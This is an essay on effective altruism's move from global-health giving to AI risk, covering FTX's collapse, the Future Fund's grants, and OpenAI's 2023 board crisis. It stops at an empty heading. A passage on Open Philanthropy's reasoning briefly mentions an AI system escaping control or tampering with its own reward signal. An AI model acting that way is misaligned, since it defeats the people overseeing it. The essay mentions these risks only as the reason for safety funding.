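# Effective altruism's turn to AI and the long-term future: the criticism after FTX and the OpenAI board crisis, and the replies

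## How effective altruism moved from global poverty to AI, up to 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. It took shape between about 2007 and 2011, and its early members gave mostly to health charities in poor countries. Over the next decade, many of its leaders and a good deal of its money shifted to the risk that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Two events made that shift a public controversy. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. A year later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many journalists blamed EA. Critics, including some members, made what is here called the detour argument, that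 the turn to AI and the long-term future had done more harm than good and that EA should return to measurable help for people alive now. Whether the argument is right depends partly on why EA turned to AI and how far it did so.

### Drowning children and bed nets

In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He argued that people in rich countries have the same duty to strangers abroad whose deaths they could prevent at modest cost.

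William MacAskill read the essay at 18. In 2009 he and Toby Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, followed two years later. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history from 2023, MacAskill and his colleagues chose the name "effective altruism" by vote after two months of debate.

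GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in the United States in 2007, supplied the movement with estimates of what charities achieve per dollar. Its staff look for charities backed by strong evidence, such as randomised trials. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, explained the appeal of giving to global poverty in a 2015 conference talk, *Why Global Poverty?* US agencies would spend roughly $9 million to avert one death, while GiveWell then put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $2,300. GiveWell's later figure was nearer $5,000, still far below what the agencies would spend.

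If donations do this much good, taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income can be a way of helping. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". A few weeks before FTX collapsed, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried described his career in these terms.

### From distant people to future people

The argument that led effective altruists to AI starts from Singer's impartiality. If a child's distance from the donor makes no moral difference, it is hard to see why her date of birth should. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued at length for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill then defended a stronger version, which holds that one can often begin judging an action by ignoring its near-term effects altogether. The journalist Dylan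 Matthews called this "an incredibly strong claim" in *The case for caring about the year 3000*.

An action's expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none, both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. Someone who cares only about expected value is therefore indifferent between them.

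The method gives enormous totals when applied to the whole future. *Cause profile long run future*, a page on the movement's website, gives an example in which humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years on Earth and, if it does, a 1% chance of then settling space and lasting 100 trillion years. The expected length of civilisation is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion, or 10 billion years. On these assumptions, even a slight cut in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) looks very valuable.

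None of this yet favors AI over other causes. On GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky observed that if existential risk includes stagnation far short of humanity's potential, almost any contribution to human empowerment might reduce it. A donor could therefore accept the whole argument and still buy bed nets.

AI stood out because of an empirical judgement, and Karnofsky's version was the most consequential. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky assessed the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. Terrorists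 or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or a system might pursue a badly specified goal and escape control. Very few people worked on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Tractability was his biggest reservation. He acknowledged that the technology might be more than a century away and that work on its risks "could easily be futile", but he thought researchers could already make progress on some technical problems, such as stopping a system from tampering with its own reward signal.

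In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also from 2016, Karnofsky recalled that he came across the argument in 2007 and doubted it because nobody with relevant expertise seemed to endorse it. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, and especially after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he came to think that most AI researchers had not considered the matter. That was a fair reason to stop counting their silence as evidence against the worry, but it did not show that any particular grant would help.

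### One standard for nets, another for AI

Outsiders had noticed the shift by 2015. Matthews attended an EA conference at Google that summer and wrote in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that computer scientists had convinced each other that computer science was the best way to save the world. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

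They reasoned that 10^52 people might live in the future, so even a minuscule cut in AI risk beats any amount of poverty relief, in a passage reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021). Matthews replied that nobody can estimate the cut. If a donation lowers the odds of doom by one in 10^17, it saves 10^35 lives in expectation. If it lowers them by one in 10^65, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life. The argument works only for someone who can tell those two probabilities apart. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's Mugging". Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quoted the passage and granted that Matthews had a point about it.

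But the people at the centre of the field mostly did not argue that way. Karnofsky reported that key staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them. In another Open Philanthropy post, he put only limited weight on the argument from huge future populations. So the Pascal objection applies to the conference attendees' argument, but largely not to the one that persuaded funders.

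Kaufman's objection is harder to answer. In the same 2015 talk, he asked how anyone working on AI risk would know whether they were making progress. People who hand out bed nets can run a trial and find out they were wrong, but researchers who prove theorems about safe AI may win the respect of mathematicians and never learn that the theorems were irrelevant because, as he put it, "Everything will still seem like it's going well."

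Two staff members of the Centre for Effective Altruism answered Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that members focused on AI were a minority, that dismissing the suffering of poor people "is not defensible", and that relieving poverty has long-term benefits of its own. These points concern the movement's attitude and do not answer Kaufman's question.

Karnofsky (2016) came closest to an answer the following spring, in *Hits-based giving*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. As in venture capital, a few enormous successes would make up for the many failures. His examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Neither donor had strong evidence in advance.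 He argued that a funder who insisted on such evidence would mostly back ideas that others had already explored, and would miss the biggest successes. Open Philanthropy would therefore not require strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. In a 2017 talk, transcribed in Open Philanthropy (2017), he said this was in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy.

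The double standard was real and deliberate. Karnofsky gave a decent reason for not demanding proof beforehand, but much less help with telling a slow success from a failure afterwards. His examples are winners picked in hindsight, a problem he acknowledged in a footnote, and he chose them based on the size of their effects "rather than on whether the impact was positive". The evidence for health programmes was also less solid than the contrast suggests. MIT Technology Review noted that researchers had seriously disputed a 2004 study behind deworming, one of GiveWell's favoured programmes, and that GiveWell still sent more than $12 million to deworming charities in 2022. The difference is that economists could rerun the deworming analysis and argue over the result.

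### How large the turn was

Measured by money, the move from global poverty to AI was smaller than the controversy suggests. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* gives rough estimates for 2019, when EA donors gave about $416 million in all. The last column covers the members who rated themselves most engaged in that year's survey of the movement.

| Cause | Money in 2019 | Share of money | Share of most engaged members working on it |
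|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | $185 million | 44% | 6% |
| Farm animal welfare | $55 million | 13% | 10% |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 10% | 4% |
| Risks from AI | $40 million | 10% | 18% |
| Building the movement, rationality, choosing causes | $26 million | 6% | 37% |

Public grant records from 2012 to the summer of 2022 total about $2.6 billion, some 63% of it for global health. Health's share fell from nearly all of the money in 2012 to a projected 54% or so for the whole of 2022. Animal welfare's projected share was around 5%, which leaves roughly two fifths for long-term risks of all kinds and for building the movement. Long-term and catastrophic risks, including AI, had received about $140 million by that August, $97 million of it from Bankman-Fried's new FTX Future Fund. The 2022 count leaves out US policy and scientific research, which the 2019 count included.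 Without them, health's share in 2019 was about 51%, so most of the decline in its share probably came before then.

Giving to global health rose in dollars. GiveWell raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021, including Open Philanthropy's contributions. GiveWell's malaria grants came to $187 million in 2021 alone, while Open Philanthropy had spent $260 million on AI risk in its entire history up to October 2022. In *Caring about the future doesn’t mean ignoring the present* (2022), the journalist Kelsey Piper cited the record year for health giving as evidence that the trade-off between present and future was a myth.

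Piper's conclusion in *Caring about the future doesn't mean ignoring the present* goes too far. One reader rejected it in a forum reply, despite working full-time on existential risk. The reader wrote that the relevant comparison is with an effective altruism that had never taken up longtermism, where support for GiveWell's charities might have grown even faster. Nobody has data on that alternative, but Piper's figures do rule out the cruder claim that EA took money away from malaria nets to pay for AI research.

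Among the most engaged members, however, three times as many worked on AI as on global poverty, as the table shows. At a 2020 meeting, the movement's leaders thought 28% of EA's money and labour should ideally go to AI and 9% to global poverty, when the actual shares were about 13% and 30%. Staff of longtermist organisations may have been overrepresented at that meeting. 80,000 Hours hoped the other causes would grow without cuts to health, but it advised anyone torn between health and an under-resourced cause to "default away from global health".

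### Four alleged costs

The detour argument bundles together several complaints, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the others.

The most direct criticism is about opportunity cost, the good that the same money or work would have done in its best alternative use. At $5,000 per life saved, Open Philanthropy's $260 million for AI would have saved about 52,000 people. That assumes Moskovitz and Tuna would have given all of it to malaria programmes and that the price per life would have stayed the same, and both assumptions favour the critics. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) makes a different complaint about diversion. She faults longtermism for drawing attention from present suffering and EA as a whole for drawing money from movements for social change, so a return to funding bed nets would not satisfy her.

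The shift can also damage effective altruism's reputation. The clearest case before FTX fell was Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon on a platform that included pandemic preparedness. A political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million on Flynn, who lost the primary. According to MIT Technology Review, one local called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". This damage can spread to the health charities, which have nothing to do with AI.

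Critics also complained that EA depended on a few rich donors with weak oversight. About 60% of the money EA deployed in 2021 came from Open Philanthropy, according to the forum post *EA is more than longtermism*. Under its 2016 rules, Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve every grant, and Karnofsky argued for keeping the number of decision-makers small. He also wrote that he lived with friends from the movement and would not bar them from advising him or seeking grants, though he promised to disclose such ties to decision-makers and to seek out opposing views. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders select, consciously or not, for ideas they already like, and that people have to "speak that language" to rise and get funding.

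The last charge is that EA made AI more dangerous, for example by helping to build the leading laboratories. Critics point to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field, but he was worried about alarmist press coverage that might lead to premature regulation. If the charge about the laboratories is right, the harm was nearly the opposite of the one he feared, and it would count against EA's turn to AI even for someone who cares only about AI risk.

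### Three questions in one dispute

Critics and defenders often merge three questions: whether the worry about AI was right, whether the spending helped, and whether EA could have avoided the downsides. Karnofsky separated the first two in 2016, when he wrote that it was unsettled whether the cause was important and whether "today's preparations will look worthwhile in retrospect". Rapid progress in AI makes the forecast look better but is little evidence of what any grant achieved, so someone can believe both that AI threatens humanity and that most of the $260 million achieved nothing.

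Some of these drawbacks may have been more avoidable than others. Money spent on AI can't also be spent on malaria, so funding AI always meant giving up some good elsewhere, but it didn't require relying on one crypto fortune. Concentrated power over grants falls somewhere in between. Karnofsky defended it as part of hits-based giving because he thought a large committee would settle on defensible grants and miss the extraordinary ones.

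## The FTX collapse and the case against longtermist giving, 2022 to early 2023

Bankman-Fried ran two businesses. Alameda Research, which he co-founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrency on its own account. FTX, which opened in 2019, was an exchange where the public deposited money and traded. On 2 November 2022 reporters revealed that much of what Alameda owned was FTT, a token FTX had created. Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its own FTT, the price crashed, and customers rushed to withdraw about $6 billion. FTX could not pay them because it had passed their deposits to Alameda. The shortfall was about $8 billion, and both companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

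A year later a New York court convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and money laundering, according to a New Statesman (2023) article on his ties to MacAskill. He is serving a 25-year sentence, Fortune (2024) reported. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to return as much as $16.3 billion to customers and other creditors, according to CoinDesk (2024).

### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). By September its commitments had passed $160 million.

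The fund's staff wanted to learn how to give money away fast. They chose 25 grants themselves, worth $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and they funded 69 of them for $27 million. The other $31 million went through "regrantors", more than 100 people who each received a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars from the fund. Staff screened the regrantors' choices for possible harms and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours. More than half of the money for AI went through regrantors.

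The Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. By then Bankman-Fried had lost nearly 94% of his wealth, Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two others wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each. ABI described some academics who never got the money they were counting on and others who were trying to return theirs before a court could order it.

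They had reason to worry, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company gave away. The largest repayment on record from an EA group came from Effective Ventures, the two charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* lists the amount as $26,786,503, which was everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money.

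Others resisted or had little left to return. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reported that the estate looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit. The Center refused the estate's request for documents about the payments, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had already spent almost all of its roughly $4 million. The estate rejected its settlement offer and filed a complaint.

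The deadline for new claims under US bankruptcy law passed in November 2024, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. One reader replied that, now that the deadline had passed, they had donated their whole Future Fund grant to GiveWell's top charities and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

### The price in lives

The table shows how many lives the fund's spending up to June 2022 could have saved elsewhere, at roughly $5,000 per life.

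| Area | Grants and investments | Amount | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 61 | $34 million | 6,800 |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 6,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 4,000 |
| Everything else | 95 | $48 million | 9,600 |

Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to four of its recommended charities saved 57,000 lives in 2021. The AI grants therefore correspond to about 7% of that total.

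A defender of the AI grants can match 4,000 lives by counting only the 8 billion people alive now, without trillions of future people. Lowering the probability of their extinction by one in two million would save 4,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 2 million). If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, the grants would have to eliminate 1/20,000 of that risk.

Nobody can measure so small a cut, so Matthews's old objection applies even to what sounds like a low bar. A reasonable person could think that 76 mostly small grants did ten times as much as they needed to, or nothing at all. They could even have done harm, if some of the research helped to speed up the technology. The benefit of the $34 million spent on effective altruism itself is even harder to measure, because it depends on what new recruits and organisations go on to do.

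The estimate for nets rests on much better evidence, but the comparison is also flawed because stolen money was never available for nets. With an $8 billion shortfall, FTX had no surplus to give away. The proper alternative to a Future Fund grant was to leave customers' deposits alone, so those customers were the first to lose from the fund's spending.

Honest donors later bore some of the cost. Effective Ventures paid part of its settlement with donations from other sources, with the donors' agreement. That money could have gone to health charities or to other work on AI.

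Critics have a stronger case against Open Philanthropy, whose money was legitimate, than against Bankman-Fried, who had no right to buy malaria nets with his customers' deposits. The philosophers Táíwò and Stein report in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million for work on AI risk and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because it sets a whole field against a single charity. Still, Open Philanthropy could have bought more nets with the $80 million.

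### Could the fund see distant risks?

The economist Tyler Cowen instead criticised the judgement of people connected with the Future Fund. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022) that hardly any of them saw the threat to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be." He therefore doubted that they could predict more complex and distant dangers.

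Effective altruists replied that Cowen was using "existential risk" in two different senses, and that skill at one kind of forecast is weak evidence of skill at another. Catching Bankman-Fried required seeing his private accounts, whereas the danger from an engineered virus depends on biology that specialists can study openly. One defender added that the fund had run a public competition for project ideas and that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed investigating the donor's integrity. He said Cowen could easily have won money by proposing it.

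I find it hard to get much about pandemics or AI from the fund's failure to spot a fraud.

 

The reply does not answer the second part of Cowen's post, which said that many existential risks come down to hubris and human frailty. The fund's staff worked on catastrophic risks, yet they depended on one donor and had nothing to fall back on when he failed. Cowen recommended investing in talent and good institutions, which someone who funds work on existential risk could do without switching to another cause.

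Táíwò and Stein did want a change of cause. They argued that fraud at a crypto company was far more likely than a "robot apocalypse", and that effective altruists only pretended to be able to manage such remote dangers. They preferred proven ways of meeting urgent needs. The break-even sum shows that a low probability alone is not enough to reject the cause. But their doubt about whether anyone can manage the danger also makes the sum hard to use.

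### An immature culture

Dylan Matthews, who had criticised the turn to AI in 2015, did not blame it for FTX. In Vox in December 2022, he pointed out that Bankman-Fried's longtermist money had gone overwhelmingly to fighting specific threats that could kill billions of people, such as pandemics. People can oppose those threats without a theory about the far future. Matthews disclosed that his section of Vox had accepted a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

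Matthews blamed an immature movement that had neglected ordinary safeguards. Nothing separated Bankman-Fried from his philanthropy, and members of his charity and political networks copied him in when they pitched ideas to Matthews. He argued that if Bankman-Fried had given his fortune to an independent foundation, his downfall would not have tainted the groups it supported.

Matthews also blamed utilitarian reasoning without limits. Cowen had once asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or about 0.1%. Matthews saw the same thinking in an unconfirmed account in which Alameda's leaders, in mid-2022, could either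 let the firm default or use FTX customers' money and stake both companies on a recovery.

One commenter on the Future Fund's resignation letter identified a simpler mistake. Bankman-Fried seemed to assume that the worst a failed gamble could do was leave him with nothing to give, but it could also do harm by ruining his customers and damaging the movement.

Longtermism was not necessary for the gamble, since a donor who cared only about malaria could talk himself into the same one. But it may have made the gamble more tempting. Someone buying bed nets eventually runs out of lives that can be saved cheaply, so a second billion does less good than the first, which is a reason to avoid risk. A donor who thinks the whole future is at stake may see no such limit on the good that more money can do.

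Matthews thought that the dominance of philosophers had blurred the line between thought experiments and practical decisions. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2022) accepted the charge of immaturity but replied that philosophy gives no one a reason to install philosopher-kings. He thought EA lacked respect for established procedures and needed advice from people with more experience of institutions, who would often be much older. Replacing 30-year-old philosophers with equally young activists, he argued, would not help.

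Other members objected that EA organisations had no say in how FTX was governed, so better governance at those organisations would not have prevented the fraud. They were probably right about the fraud, but this is a weaker defence of the decision to promote Bankman-Fried and rely so heavily on his money.

### Who had been warned

Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, thought the problem was how the movement handled power. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she described going to MacAskill in February 2022 with a list of reforms, including reporting conflicts of interest, rewarding whistleblowers, finding donors outside EA and putting some grantmaking under democratic control. She spent an hour in his office and sent a follow-up email, but by her account nothing came of it. MacAskill told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse.

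Cremer denied that longtermism was the root cause. She objected that arguments about the far future cannot be checked, which leaves more room for self-deception. She also described a leaked 2019 draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism of a system for scoring conference attendees. It gave low scores to applicants working on global poverty or climate change, and the highest to those working on AI or for EA organisations. The person who initiated the measure told her it was ultimately discarded. Even so, the draft suggests that some staff had come to value people by the cause they worked on, despite the movement's public claims to welcome many causes.

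In a forum discussion of *How effective altruists ignored risk*, one reader defended the movement by arguing that the investors Temasek, Sequoia Capital and SoftBank had also missed the fraud, despite having billions at stake and far more financial expertise. Another replied that those investors had been hurrying to close deals in a hot market, while prominent effective altruists had known Bankman-Fried for years.

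What they had heard about him therefore matters. Many of Alameda's early staff were effective altruists, and a group of them left together in 2018. In the comments under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends in the group, listed its concerns: extreme risks, poor controls on money, and a company that Bankman-Fried had registered in his name alone despite an agreement to share ownership. One former employee disputed parts of this summary and said there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Another remembered telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and assumed they had taken it as hyperbole. This person had also heard that others spoke to people in leadership roles, but did not know exactly what they said.

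A commenter from Lightcone had heard much more. Almost everyone they asked said to assume that Bankman-Fried lied substantially more than most people, and many seemed afraid that he would retaliate, but none expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone took his money anyway, partly reasoning that this left better funders with more to spend elsewhere. But another person who asked around among leaders in 2021 learned only that early Alameda had gone through a difficult split.

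These recollections, some of them anonymous, date from the days after the collapse and do not show that any leader knew about the theft. The 2018 complaints could not have been about FTX's customers, because FTX did not yet exist. The law firm Mintz later investigated for Effective Ventures, conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including the trustees, had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published no further details and acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. Leaders who did not know of the fraud could still have heard enough to stop holding Bankman-Fried up as an example.

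A safe way to report misconduct, as Cremer proposed, might have helped people who were afraid of Bankman-Fried compare what they knew. Her proposal for democratic grantmaking looks less useful here, because the Future Fund had already spread decisions among more than 100 regrantors, and all of them were still spending Bankman-Fried's money. Cremer conceded that standard measures can fail, citing Enron, which reported its conflicts of interest thoroughly and still evaded the rules.

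About ten anonymous members made a similar case in *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words, mostly written before the crash. They argued that EA welcomed small technical corrections but resisted criticism of its leaders, its donors or its basic assumptions. Their best example came from a contest for criticism of EA. One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, warned against relying on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and won no prize. Most of the contributors worked on existential risk themselves, and they wanted the movement to do that work with more outside expertise and less deference.

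After the collapse, Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors and began turning its projects into independent organisations. This spread out control but did not bring in new donors. Without Bankman-Fried's money, groups working on existential risk depended even more heavily on Open Philanthropy.

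## The OpenAI board crisis and the call to return to global poverty, late 2023

Open Philanthropy's money had also given effective altruists a say in running OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. Scott Alexander recounts in a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* that the seat later went to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked for Open Philanthropy.

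OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm to raise capital but left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors or staff. They could fire the chief executive, and they had to put safety ahead of the company's success and even its survival.

### Five days in November

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president), and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley had close ties to effective altruism.

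On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the firing moments before the announcement.

Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the firing derailed a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. OpenAI promised an independent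 review.

### Two opposite complaints

While the directors stayed silent, others linked the firing to effective altruism. Chris Lehane, a communications strategist helping Altman, insisted that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism for endangering the benefits of AI. Roberts (2023), who quoted Armstrong in Fortune, admitted that the full story was complicated but thought it a safe bet that the affair would make the movement even less popular.

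The news site Semafor made a more specific charge, that three of the six directors had deep ties to effective altruism and that the movement suffered from a "strange detachment from practical expertise". The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this director by director in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Toner's name appeared 87 times on the movement's online forum and McCauley's 24 times, so OpenAI's earlier claim that none of its directors were effective altruists was false. D'Angelo's name had never appeared there, and Semafor's evidence about him was mainly that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company. Lovely also pointed out that D'Angelo and Sutskever, half of the group that fired Altman, had co-founded companies worth billions, which makes it odd to blame the bungled firing on two colleagues' lack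 of practical expertise.

Some effective altruists had a different complaint, that OpenAI was driving a dangerous race and Open Philanthropy had helped it. At $5,000 per life, the 2017 grant could have saved about 6,000 people from malaria, and in these critics' view it had done harm instead. The money itself probably mattered little in the long run, since Microsoft invested more than 300 times as much in 2023 alone. The grant may have had more effect by making OpenAI respectable to researchers who cared about safety, but nobody can quantify that.

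Both complaints could be right. Effective altruists may have helped OpenAI grow in 2017 and then damaged it in 2023. In that case, Open Philanthropy gained very little from its board seat, because Toner lost the seat within five days of the one time she used it against Altman.

### Why the board fired Altman

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

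OpenAI kept the full report private, as OODAloop (2024) noted, and it had a commercial interest in announcing that nobody had thought its products unsafe. The finding about the board's motive is more believable because people with different interests agreed with it. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company that weekend, denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner, who had lost her seat and had no reason to protect OpenAI, said the issue was honesty.

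In a May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune (2024) reported, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright. She said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman failed to disclose that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to force her out. The ChatGPT example is one of the weaker ones. OpenAI had made the underlying model available months earlier and expected little from the launch, so Altman may not have thought it worth a board discussion.

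Sutskever's testimony is the strongest evidence against the idea of an effective altruist coup. He did not belong to the movement, and he had once supported removing Toner from the board. Yet the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, records him saying that he had been considering replacing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email and thought the board should fire Altman.

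The memo was also less reliable than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing the witnesses he had named. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. That supports part of Semafor's criticism, though inexperience with boards is not specific to effective altruists.

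Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out more testimony when it went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competing AI company, accused Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Toner again described a "pattern of behavior", including resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Altman denied being dishonest. Murati, however, confirmed some of what Sutskever had only heard from her. In recorded testimony, she said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had wronged him, but it did not have to decide why the board had fired Altman.

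The accounts conflict most over safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré 2026). McCauley testified about lies and "repeated crisis events", and doubted that the board could still oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (Piedmont Exedra). This testimony is hard to reconcile with a summary that leaves safety out.

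Most likely, the directors minded being misled more because they were responsible for a dangerous technology, though they did not think any particular product was dangerous. A person doesn't have to be an effective altruist to take that view. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive lying about a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyers' version of the facts was true.

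Two episodes after the firing look worse for the movement. In the first, executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would defeat its mission. Toner replied that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was correct as a statement of the rules, because the board's duty was to humanity and not to the company. But many people took it as fanaticism, and it was badly received by people who were about to lose their jobs. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think this was such a case.

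The other episode was a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival whose early investors included Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. One of them, Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, was on the call. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more open to the idea than he was, Toner most of all. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied arranging the call and said Sutskever was wrong about the others' support. The talks ended almost at once. Even if Sutskever's account is right, the talks are evidence of what some directors considered after firing Altman, but little evidence of why they fired him.

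Effective altruism still mattered to the outcome. Sutskever and D'Angelo could not have outvoted the rest of the six-member board by themselves. The movement had helped Toner get her seat, and she and McCauley supplied two of the majority's four votes, even if they voted for reasons that a director with no interest in the movement could have shared.

### Opposite lessons

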